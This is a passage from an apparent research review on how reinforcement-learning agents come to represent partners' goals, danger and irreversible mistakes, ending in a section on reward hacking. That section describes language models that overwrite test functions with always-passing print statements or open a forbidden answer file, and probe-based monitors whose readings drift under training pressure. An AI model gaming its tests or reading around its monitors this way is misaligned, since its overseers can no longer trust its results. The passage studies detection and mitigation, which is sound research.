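Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, measured how much other players affect an agent's choices. They took a starting position $s_b$, moved one object $b$ to a random place to get $s_{b'}$, and compared the agent's action probabilities in the two:

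$$\text{CPD}(\pi,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{b'})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_b)\big)\big]$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. After six weeks, these ratios had fallen below 5 and 10. The measure doesn't depend on how predictable the other players are, because the researchers place them at random and look only at the agent's first action. The drop in the ratios is good evidence that agents come to take others into account during training, but it concerns other players' positions, not their goals.

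Liu and colleagues also used probes to predict future game events from the activations of five snapshots of differing strength, and the predictions were better for stronger snapshots. But the probes used full games, and games between stronger players may be easier to predict. The researchers also averaged over many kinds of event, so the result doesn't isolate what an agent represents about its teammates or opponents.

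*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to showing how representations of another agent's goals develop during training. It trained a network to predict recorded behaviour in a grid world and probed it at several stages for the subgoal behind the behaviour. The subgoals became decodable although nobody had labelled them, but probes did worse on networks trained beyond 100,000 steps. A goal representation can evidently become harder to decode after it has formed. The network only predicted recordings and had no partners to coordinate with, so an agent learning from reward might develop differently.

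### Separating the agent's learning from its partners'

An experiment to answer the question could use the landmark game, with separate weights for each agent, shuffled order and several training runs. Researchers would save checkpoints from before training onwards. They should probe every agent checkpoint with partners from every stage of training. Using only partners from the same stage would repeat the original problem, because the agent and its partners would change together.

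Partners may also behave differently depending on who they play with, so the researchers should record games by early and late partners, then show every agent checkpoint the same recordings from one player's position. They would fit a new probe for each combination of partner and checkpoint, using the partner's final landmark as the label.

Raw accuracy would be misleading if late partners have favourite landmarks. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of how agents learn to track hidden states, uses a score called recovery:

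$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{maj}}{1-\text{maj}}$$

Here acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most common label. If a probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 92% while the constant guess rises from 40% to 90%, recovery falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The recovery scores in this table are invented:

| | Recordings of early partners | Recordings of late partners |
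|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Late agent | 0.25 | 0.60 |

If a study tested agents only with partners from the same stage, measured recovery would rise from 0.10 to 0.60. But replacing early partners with late ones raises the early agent's score by 0.30 without any change to the agent. The agent's own learning adds 0.15 with early partners and 0.20 with late ones. Within each column, the recordings, the labels and the score of a probe on the raw observation stay the same, so any increase must come from the agent's network. Scoring games separately by where the player in the agent's position ended up would prevent the probe from using that player's destination as a clue.

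To find out when in training the behaviour appears, researchers could pair each checkpoint with partners that always go to the same landmarks, and count how often the agent heads for the one left free. A rate reliably above one third, the rate expected by chance, would show that the agent responds to its partners. Counting where the agent heads is better than measuring the team's success, because early in training an agent may respond to its partners but move too clumsily for the team to succeed.

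Researchers could then use steering to test whether the agent uses the representation. When a partner is heading for landmark 1 and landmark 2 is free, they would edit the agent's activations to represent the partner as heading for landmark 2. If the agent switches to landmark 1, and random edits of the same size don't have this effect, it is acting on its estimate of the partner's goal.

A second group of agents could train on the same game but earn reward only for reaching an assigned landmark, with no penalty for collisions. These agents would see their partners just as often but have no reason to anticipate them. If their partners' goals became equally decodable at the same point in training, the representation would probably be a by-product of processing the scene rather than something the agents learned to help them coordinate.

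## How danger and expected loss come to be represented

Other agents in an environment may be opponents or predators, in which case predicting their actions also means predicting a loss. Whether a network learns to represent such dangers depends partly on what it is trained to predict, and the usual training objective leaves out a large part of risk.

### What different critics have to predict

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates the value of a situation, and the algorithm uses the estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic and the policy often share most of their layers, so training the critic also changes the activations the policy uses to choose actions.

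The usual critic learns the expected return. Training adjusts its output $v$ to reduce the squared error $\mathbb{E}[(Z-v)^2]$, where $Z$ is the return the agent gets. The error is smallest when $v$ is the mean of $Z$. Suppose one action always returns 5, while another returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. The mean return of the second action is also 9 − 4 = 5, so the correct output is 5 for both, and the critic can minimize its error without representing the difference between them.

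Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does separate them. It is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du$$

Here $q_u(Z)$ is the $u$-quantile, the value that the return is at or below with probability $u$. For the worst tenth of outcomes, CVaR is 5 for the safe action and −40 for the risky one. For the worst fifth, half of the risky action's outcomes are −40 and half are 10, so its CVaR is −15. When $\alpha$ is 1, CVaR is the mean, and the two actions tie again.

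A distributional critic learns the whole spread of returns. One common version outputs several quantiles, say ten, and training penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For the lowest quantile, it penalises an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This output therefore settles at −40 for the risky action, while the other nine settle at 10. If an action is risky in some situations and safe in others, the network can get these outputs right only if its activations distinguish those situations. The agent may still take the risk, because many agents with distributional critics choose the action with the highest mean return. A probe could then find a risk representation that has no effect on behaviour.

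A cost critic needs a second signal besides reward. The designers define a cost, such as 1 for every accident, and train a separate critic to predict the total cost to come. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return that keeps the expected cost below a limit $d$, usually by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]-d)$$

and raising the weight $\lambda$ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. This can cover harm that doesn't affect the agent's reward, such as the flattened flowerbed, but only if the designers thought to include it. A cost critic also predicts an average, so a one in ten chance of one accident looks the same to it as a one in a hundred chance of ten.

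| Critic | Output for the safe action | Output for the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 5 |
| Distribution of returns, as ten quantiles | 5 ten times | −40 once, 10 nine times |
| Expected cost, if the −40 outcome counts as one accident | 0 | 0.1 |

Training a critic to predict only the expected return can still lead it to represent many dangers. If the risky action takes several steps to play out, the expected return falls to −40 as soon as the bad outcome is certain, and the critic has to recognise that situation to predict the drop. But it can miss a danger that a high reward offsets. No published study seems to have trained the same agent with each kind of critic and probed the checkpoints for danger. Most of the evidence on agents trained from scratch comes from networks that learned expected returns.

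### Threats and king safety in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues provide the fullest record of how danger-like concepts develop across checkpoints in AlphaZero. Its network has 20 blocks of layers and two outputs, a probability for each possible next move and the expected result of the game. The expected result is a mean, so a certain draw gets the same value as an even chance of winning or losing. During play, AlphaZero also searches through sequences of moves, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Training pushes the network's move probabilities towards those the search produces.

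The researchers refitted their probes for every block and checkpoint, always on positions from the same 100,000 human games, with a penalty that made each probe rely on few activations. Several of their concepts describe dangers:

| Concept | What the label records | Where probes can read it in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Whether the player's king is under attack | Increasingly well over the early blocks |
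| Queen capture | Whether one side can take the other's queen | Increasingly well over the early blocks |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate in one move if the player passed | Increasingly well through the whole network |
| Threats | A score for attacks on pieces, from the chess engine Stockfish 8 | Best at an early block, then much worse |

Many of the tested concepts were hard for probes to read at any depth in the model until about 32,000 training steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. The probes then improved quickly.

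The mate threat is the clearest danger of the four, because it concerns something the opponent could do next. McGrath and colleagues take the probe's success to mean that the network itself, and not only the search, looks at least one move ahead. The errors of another probe, for Stockfish's overall score of a position, also suggest this. In all 12 extreme cases where this probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score doesn't include such captures, because its search deals with them separately, but AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected the loss of the queen.

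In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues report that the threats score became more readable during training and then less readable as AlphaZero grew stronger. The decline is misleading, because AlphaZero was not becoming worse at handling threats. The later blocks may discard the information after using it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. The score also includes Stockfish's evaluation of how serious each threat is, and a stronger AlphaZero may evaluate threats differently.

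King safety is a Stockfish score too. It depends on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how well pawns shelter it. McGrath and colleagues plot how readable it is, but discuss it mainly in connection with the network's value output. At each checkpoint, they fitted a formula that predicts this output from six concept scores:

$$\hat v=\tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

Here $c$ is the list of scores and $w$ the list of weights. Material, roughly the worth of the pieces on the board, began to receive weight at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. The formula uses the labels and not the activations. It therefore shows that the network began to assign higher values to positions with a safer king, but not that the network computes king safety itself.

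The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, looked for differences in play across 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints, without having seen these results. He thought the version at 64,000 steps differed from the one at 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety, with the older version underestimating its opponent's attacks and overestimating its own. In his view, AlphaZero was much better by 128,000 steps at judging which attacks would succeed. Because the checkpoints are far apart and the games reflect the search as well as the network, this comparison can't establish whether the network's evaluation changed before its play.

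Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, where danger is only a few moves away, before slower positional play. Match results support this slightly. The version at 64,000 steps was 365 rating points stronger than the one at 32,000 when games started from tactical openings, and 343 points stronger when they started from quiet ones.

McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe restricted to few activations may miss information spread over the board. If the network represents danger to a queen at whichever square the queen occupies, such a probe may read only the squares where queens are most often in danger. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies danger. Experiments to rule this out are difficult in chess, because changing one danger on the board often changes others. McGrath and colleagues did not try steering, so it remains unknown whether AlphaZero uses the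 representations they found.

### The search finds threats first

AlphaZero's network learns from its search, so one would expect the search to handle a threat before the network can. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, found this order in a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to build a chain across the board. A player can link two pieces with a bridge, which leaves two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, and the pieces connect.

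Researchers examined 21 training checkpoints of an agent that plays on a nine-by-nine board. For each of several board patterns, they built 100 test boards on which the opponent attacks the pattern and the agent loses unless it replies correctly. The agent improved on these tests about halfway through training, and its search began to pass them before the network's own move choices did. The network's preference for the correct reply began to grow even earlier, but for one pattern, the bridge, it did not become strong enough to act on until about 60% of the way through training.

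Lovering and colleagues also used probes to see where the network represents these patterns. Patterns that could decide the game immediately were most readable in the final layers, and those that would matter only later in the middle layers. This fits the chess result, where the mate threat became more readable all the way through the network.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all the tests with attacks call for the same general response, which is to stop a chain that is about to win. The agent might therefore pass some of them by detecting an imminent loss, without recognising the particular pattern. The researchers also did not test whether the network fails to defend on the same boards where it fails to represent the pattern, so the link between the probe results and the network's play is again a correlation.

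### Predators and a robot gripper

Danger is easy to label in board games because the rules define a loss. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents in ForageWorld, a survival game in which danger is less predictable. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, but the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window. It has to find food and water, sleep, and escape predators that appear near the food. It earns 0.5 points per step when its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that drops below. Predators therefore affect the reward only by injuring or killing the agent.

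The trained agents' behaviour shows that predators influenced their plans, because when they chose which food patch to return to, they tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured each choice 50 steps before the agent ate, so the agent was often responding to something outside its observation window. It must have remembered something about its earlier visits, though this could have been lost health rather than predators.

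Early in training, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel further and make more tools, while their defence against predators improved only gradually. Much of the improvement in avoiding predators came late in training.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders on the agent's activations to predict its position. They found that the agent's memory carried information about where it had been and where it would be, up to 50–100 steps away, and that the decoders became more accurate over training. They regard this as evidence of implicit planning by a network without a built-in model of the world. But these agents were also trained to output their current position. For agents trained without this objective, the decoders did no better than chance.

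Reward alone didn't produce a position representation that the decoders could read, even though knowing its position would have helped the agent in large arenas. It could likewise fail to produce a readable representation of danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the activations and the state of the environment at every step, so researchers could use such records to train a decoder to predict whether a predator will injure the agent within the next 50 steps. The decoders in the paper predict position, so ForageWorld provides evidence about planning in the agent's activations, but evidence about danger only in its behaviour.

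An earlier study, *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021), followed activations through training more directly, but it measured reward. The study trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot gripper, projected their activations into three dimensions at several stages of training, and coloured each point by the reward the gripper received. For an agent that learned from camera images, points with similar rewards moved closer together between episodes 5,000 and 10,000. The agent began to make real progress at about the same time. In a harder task with a randomly placed object, every image produced the same point in another agent's activations by episode 5,000, and that agent never learned the task.

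McInroe and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a well-organised representation before it can learn good actions. The collapse is good evidence for a weak version of this claim, since an agent that can't distinguish its inputs can't respond differently to them. The rest of the evidence is a visual impression from checkpoints thousands of episodes apart. Agents given images compressed by a separately trained network had orderly activations even with random weights, so some of the order can come from the input. The study also doesn't show how the network represents failure, because the researchers plotted only the gripper's successful episodes.

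### An agent that asks for help too late

A network's activations can be used to detect a problem only if the network represents that problem. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this with a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the far right. They placed it in 1,000 levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent could ask an expert agent for help, and the expert would then choose the next action.

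In the first set of methods, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. Even rare requests worked better than no help, but they were poorly timed. The agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of requests, probably because some of those requests came early in the level.

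The researchers then applied an anomaly detector to the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. This spread the requests over the whole level and did about as well as asking at random, but the requests had no apparent relation to the coin.

To find out what useful information the activations contained, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks, this time on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. The network that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received the agent's activations called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to do so near ledges, where coins often lay.

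Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. This is plausible because running to the far right always led to the coin during training. Training would have favored representing monsters, however, since an agent that runs into one gets no reward. The evidence about the coin is indirect, and probing each layer for the coin's position would be a better test. Running the same probe on earlier checkpoints would show whether the network had once carried this information and then lost it.

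The late requests also show why an agent's uncertainty about its next action is a poor measure of danger. An agent that confidently heads the wrong way becomes uncertain only when its usual behaviour stops working.

### Robot models shown videos of accidents

Some robot models are built on networks already trained on large numbers of images and texts, so they might respond to danger even if they have never incurred a loss. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) tested three such models on 1,506 computer-generated videos in which a robot causes harm, for example by dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire. Each model received one frame at a time with the instruction "complete the household task".

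Vo and Phung measured how unusual each change in the activations was compared with changes in calm parts of the videos, before any harm was visible. Leaving out a small correction, their score is

$$Q=\sqrt{\sum_j\frac{(\delta_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the rate of change of activation $j$ between two successive sampled frames, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate in calm frames. In the parts of the models that process images and language, the score rose as the harm approached and peaked when it became visible. The parts that generate actions responded less.

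Much of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Calm frames come from the beginning of a video, and generated videos drift away from their starting image over time. In a comparison of frames at the same number of seconds into the video, the rise before the harm disappeared in one of the two datasets, leaving only the peak at impact. The rise persisted in the other dataset, but motion could contribute to it, since things tend to move more just before an accident. Most of the accidents in that dataset were also timed by an automatic method, which was late by a median of 0.4 seconds in a check against manual timings. Some of the frames counted as "before" may therefore already have shown the harm.

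Matching frames for the amount of visual change reduced the difference in the image and language parts to about a third of its original size. The strongest remaining result comes from one model, GR00T N1.7, whose language activations stayed unusual after the harm became visible, even when the researchers matched frames for elapsed time, visual change and type of danger. Because this response follows visible harm, it is weaker evidence that the model represents risk than an earlier response would be.

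The models' first actions mostly moved the gripper towards the danger, although one model showed no clear tendency on one dataset. Vo and Phung did not compare these actions with actions in calm frames, so the models may just have been reaching for the nearest object. The researchers also had to reconstruct the positions of gripper and danger from single images, and kept only 981 of 2,556 scenes.

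Vo and Phung studied frozen models, so their results can't show when in training any response to danger appeared. They could learn more about its origin by showing the same videos to the underlying vision and language models and to checkpoints from robot training. In the robot model π0.5, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a signal for task progress was present before any robot training, and a signal for danger might be too.

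### Mistakes that can't be undone

Some errors matter more than others because no later action can repair them. No published study seems to have probed a Sokoban agent for whether it represents that a position has become unsolvable. Bush and colleagues probed for the routes of the agent and the boxes, not for whether a level could still be solved. The closest result is that AlphaZero represents mate threats, but a player can often still parry those.

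Sokoban would suit such a study well. When an agent that usually solves its levels gets stuck, its expected return falls by most of a 10-point bonus, so training should strongly push even a critic that learns only the expected return to represent the mistake. A solver program could label every position as solvable or unsolvable regardless of which checkpoint is playing, so researchers could use both fixed and refitted probes.

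A probe could detect a box in a corner from the few squares around it, so the test should include positions that are unsolvable for less obvious reasons, such as a box that seals a corridor with a target at the far end. The probe might also respond to low expected return in general. Researchers could check this by comparing unsolvable positions with solvable ones that are so difficult that the checkpoint usually fails. If the probe still separated the two groups when the critic's estimates were equal, the network would contain information about irreversibility itself.

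The more important test would look for the representation one step before the fatal push, when the agent could still avoid sealing the corridor, because a representation that appears only afterward would be of little use for preventing the push. If the activations at some checkpoint already distinguish fatal pushes from harmless ones but the agent makes both, researchers could strengthen that signal by steering and see whether the agent stops making the fatal ones.

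## Reward hacking in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A Sokoban agent starts with random weights, so any representation of a fatal push has to form while it learns to play. A language model has already trained on text about exam cheating, faked figures and programmers who switch off a failing test, so it may represent cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning might then make the model act on this representation more often rather than create a new one.

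Researchers have mostly studied this question through reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. In a typical case, a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes automatic tests, and it changes the tests so that any program passes.

If the recruitment hypothesis is right, a direction for cheating should be readable before reinforcement learning starts, change little during training, and become active in more attempts as hacking spreads. But the same would be true if the model merely recognised cheating in text it had just written. A language model processes its own output as it writes, so after it writes a fake test, its activations may represent "fake test" just as they would if somebody else had written it. To separate recruitment from recognition, researchers need a signal from before the hack, or an intervention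 that changes whether the hack happens.

### Models that replace their own tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. They chose these models because both predate the routine use of reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, so any hacking was unlikely to come from earlier training of that kind. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could replace the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

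Training lasted 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at 16 problems. Phi and Llama went through the same sequence in all five runs. During roughly the first 10 steps, in many attempts the models replaced the test function, but their own programs failed the new tests. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that they went back to replacing the tests, now with print statements that always pass. By the end, Phi hacked 99.9% of the evaluation problems and Llama 78.9%.

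Wu and Tang call the attempts in the first 10 steps failed hacking. This may be too strong, because careful programmers also write functions full of real checks to test their own work. Some of the attempts may have come from an ordinary habit of writing tests, which happened to overwrite the official ones. Hacking began at step 1 on Wu and Tang's interpretation and at about step 25 on the other.

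The return to hacking depended on how often honest attempts succeeded. On easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to hacking, though Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct attempts could influence each update, lower limits brought the return sooner in both models. The training algorithm, GRPO, suggests why. It compares attempts at the same problem and reinforces each one in proportion to its advantage,

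$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Suppose one of 16 attempts hacks and earns 3.5 points while the rest earn 0.5. Its advantage is 3.9. If seven of the others solve the problem honestly and also earn 3.5, the advantage of the hack falls to 1. A hack is reinforced almost four times as strongly when nothing else in the group works.

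### A direction for shortcuts

To look for a representation of cheating, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. None of the pairs concerned programming. In one shortcut pair, the speaker either closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, or fixes the underlying problem. From 60 of the pairs they calculated a direction,

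$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+-h_i^-)$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations at the last token of the two sentences, taken from layers 60–75% of the way through the network. On the other 20 pairs, the sentence that expressed the concept always scored higher along $d$.

They did this separately for three versions of each model: the original, one trained without access to the tests, and one trained with access. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Every direction in the trained models had a similarity of at least 0.99 with its counterpart in the original, so the angle between the two was at most about 8 degrees.

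The concept was therefore readable before reinforcement learning and stayed where it was, as the recruitment hypothesis predicts. But the result was the same for all three concepts, and for the model that had no opportunity to hack, so it may mean only that 200 steps of training barely changed how the models encode everyday sentences. The comparison also used no checkpoints from the middle of training, when the behaviour was changing.

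Wu and Tang tracked how individual attempts scored along the shortcut direction at every step. The average score rose closely alongside the hacking rate in models with access to the tests and stayed flat in models without it. The score separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen attempt of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs of only 0.51–0.57. Scores for deception rose modestly, and scores for awareness of evaluation rose in Phi but hardly in Llama.

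The average score would follow the hacking rate even if the model's representations never changed. Suppose that throughout training, every hack scores 2 and every other attempt scores 0. The average is then 0.2 when 10% of attempts are hacks and 1.8 when 90% are. The two curves rise together, so the lead time is zero by construction. To show that an inclination to cheat grows before the behaviour, a study would have to use attempts that are not hacks, or activations recorded before the model starts writing its program. Wu and Tang set no onset threshold for either curve, so they don't report a lead time.

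The score presumably came from the model's attempts, so the AUC of 0.97 may largely reflect hacks that the model had already written. When Wu and Tang later used the score as a training penalty, they described it as coming from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In that case, all 16 attempts at a problem would have the same activations and the same score. If the penalty compared attempts at the same problem, as GRPO normally does, it would have been zero, yet it did reduce hacking.

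Their interventions provide limited evidence that the model uses the shortcut direction. When they removed any positive component along it while the model was generating its training attempts, hacking fell to 72.3% of evaluation problems for Phi and 53.4% for Llama. They report no comparison with removing a random direction. They also tried two ways of lowering the reward for attempts that scored high along the shortcut direction. Subtracting an amount that didn't depend on the size of the reward reduced hacking to 64.8% for Phi and 47.8% for Llama, while cutting the reward in proportion to its size reduced it to 24.9% and 15.1%. These reductions don't establish that the model uses the direction to hack, because a penalty could work even if the direction only reflected the model's recognition of hacks.

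### When a probe's reading enters the reward

Wu and Tang measured the stable directions in models whose training did not depend on those directions. A probe-based penalty adds a new training pressure because it makes the reward depend on the activations that the probe reads.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to combine numbers from a file to reach a target. A second file contained the target, and the prompt included an instruction not to open it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened this file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

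The researchers then subtracted an internal score from the reward. Depending on the run, the score came from a linear probe fitted before training to distinguish forbidden from permitted actions, or from a direction calculated from synthetic examples of honest and dishonest software engineering. With either score, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, while a random direction had no such effect. Honest solutions rose to 96–98%. However, the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the model may have learned to pick that number instead of doing the arithmetic.

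A direction from software engineering worked on a number puzzle, which is better evidence of a general, pre-existing representation of cheating than Wu and Tang's cosines. The behaviour also spread between tasks. After ordinary training on the number puzzle, the model opened a forbidden solution file in 99% of chess puzzles, up from 30%, though it had never trained on chess. Training may have led the model to use a general representation of cheating, or it may simply have taught the model a habit of opening every available file.

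The researchers tested the original probe on checkpoints from every tenth update, running each one on the same recorded attempts by the original model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and the original probe started at 0.98.

| How the score entered training | Original probe after training | Refitted probe |
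|---|---|---|
| Through the reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Through the reward and directly through the activations | 0.57 by update 150 | 0.97–0.98 |

In both cases a refitted linear probe recovered the information at every checkpoint, so only the encoding had changed. The difference between the rows comes from the gradient, the change in the weights that training makes in response to a penalty. If $c$ is the penalty for an attempt $\tau$, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces it, then

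$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[c]=\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta c\big]$$

The first part makes penalised attempts less likely. The second changes the activations used to calculate the penalty. An ordinary reward penalty treats $c$ as a fixed number, so it omits the second part.

Leaving it out did not keep the original probe fully accurate. In one of the runs in the top row, the score came from a different language model, so the penalty did not depend on the trained model's activations. The original probe still lost about a tenth of its accuracy, which suggests that some drift comes from reinforcement learning in general.

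Clear drift can also occur when a penalty is applied only through the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a replaceable test function, much as Wu and Tang had. They measured drift as the difference between a probe's scores on the activations of the trained and original models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's score was lower by an average of 0.24 over ten runs (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37). The drift appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour, so it could not have served as an early warning.

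*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for a similar penalty. Its activation monitor remained accurate as training changed the model, and the share of passing programs that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The studies used different models, probes and penalty strengths, so it isn't clear which of these determines how much the encoding drifts.

These results are compatible with the stable directions. Wu and Tang calculated a new direction in each model, so their method is closer to a refitted probe than a fixed one, and refitted probes did well here too. They also used everyday sentences and models trained without a penalty. The difference in training pressure probably explains much of the contrast. In the number puzzle, with the task and model held fixed, changing how the score entered training changed the original probe's accuracy by about 0.3.

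The two measures can also diverge because a probe can keep working after the direction it was fitted to has moved a long way. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues found that a refitted direction in Mistral-7B had rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUC had fallen only from 0.87 to 0.84. Repeating Wu and Tang's cosine comparison on the models they trained with a penalty would be a useful next test.

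### Attempts, successes and fine-tuned models

Where a monitor places the start of hacking depends on the labels it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming contest problems. In each attempt, the model had up to three rounds to write code and see the test results. About 20% of the attempts contained a shortcut (calculated here from their counts), and only some of these shortcuts got past the tests.

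The researchers trained some monitors to detect only successful hacks and others to detect all shortcut attempts, successful or not. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful hacks detected those hacks with AUCs of 0.88–0.99, but scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at detecting all shortcut attempts. A score below 0.5 means that a monitor usually ranks a shortcut below an honest attempt. Monitors trained on all shortcut attempts scored 0.96 or higher. In a run like Wu and Tang's, a monitor trained only on successes might therefore miss the first 10 steps and detect hacking only after step 25.

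Jiang and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, so a monitor could not do well only by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on. Their best monitor reached an AUC of 0.997, but it combined activations with features of the finished files. They also tested monitors partway through the final round, with 10% to 90% of the text complete. They note that this measures time before the end of the round, not before the shortcut begins. A monitor could be accurate at the halfway point because the model had already written the shortcut.

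*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) studied models that had learned to hack from examples, without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned three models on mixtures in which 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the examples showed reward hacking. They trained a monitor, which combined a sparse autoencoder with linear classifiers, on only the 0 and 100 percent cases. Across the mixtures, the monitor's score rose with the share of hacking examples, but levelled off at the higher shares in the Qwen model.

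Each point on the curve is a separate model that had finished fine-tuning, so the result shows how the signal depends on the training data, not when it appears during training. The labels recorded which model had written an answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so the monitor may partly have detected other differences between the two datasets. Agreement with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers is reassuring on this point, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.96 for the models trained on any hacking examples.

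Wilhelm and colleagues describe the signal as often emerging early in an answer, but the timing varied between models. The signal was strongest near the start of the written reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen.

### Forecasting onset from behaviour alone

Researchers can predict when hacking will take over without looking inside the model. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each programming problem: that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. At every simulated step it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and updates them. In simplified form, the update is

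$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities, $B_t$ counts the outcomes in the batch, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The function $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. The simulator learns both from real training runs. Because they depend on the whole batch, a successful hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely.

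Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. They used it to forecast onset for eight new training set-ups of a model with 4 billion weights, and ran each set-up ten times to check. The forecasts of median onset had a relative error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual onsets. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, so onset evidently varies a good deal from run to run.

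The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. One model that hacked more at the outset took longer to reach the halfway mark than another that hacked less. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. By searching for a better order, they found one that allowed 96.6% more training before onset. Even an accurate probe therefore can't predict the onset from the starting model alone.

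The simulator requires earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a way to detect the hack, so it can forecast how a known exploit will spread but not whether a model will discover an unknown one.

### Is there an internal signal before the first hacks?

None of these studies shows an internal signal that precedes the first hacks. In Wu and Tang's runs, the models replaced tests from the first step, and the shortcut score rose together with the hacking rate. In the number puzzle, about 15% of attempts already opened the forbidden file at the start, and the rate rose to 100% within ten updates. Fel and colleagues probed checkpoints ten updates apart, which is too far apart to show whether any signal came first. Wong and colleagues found that drift followed the hacks.

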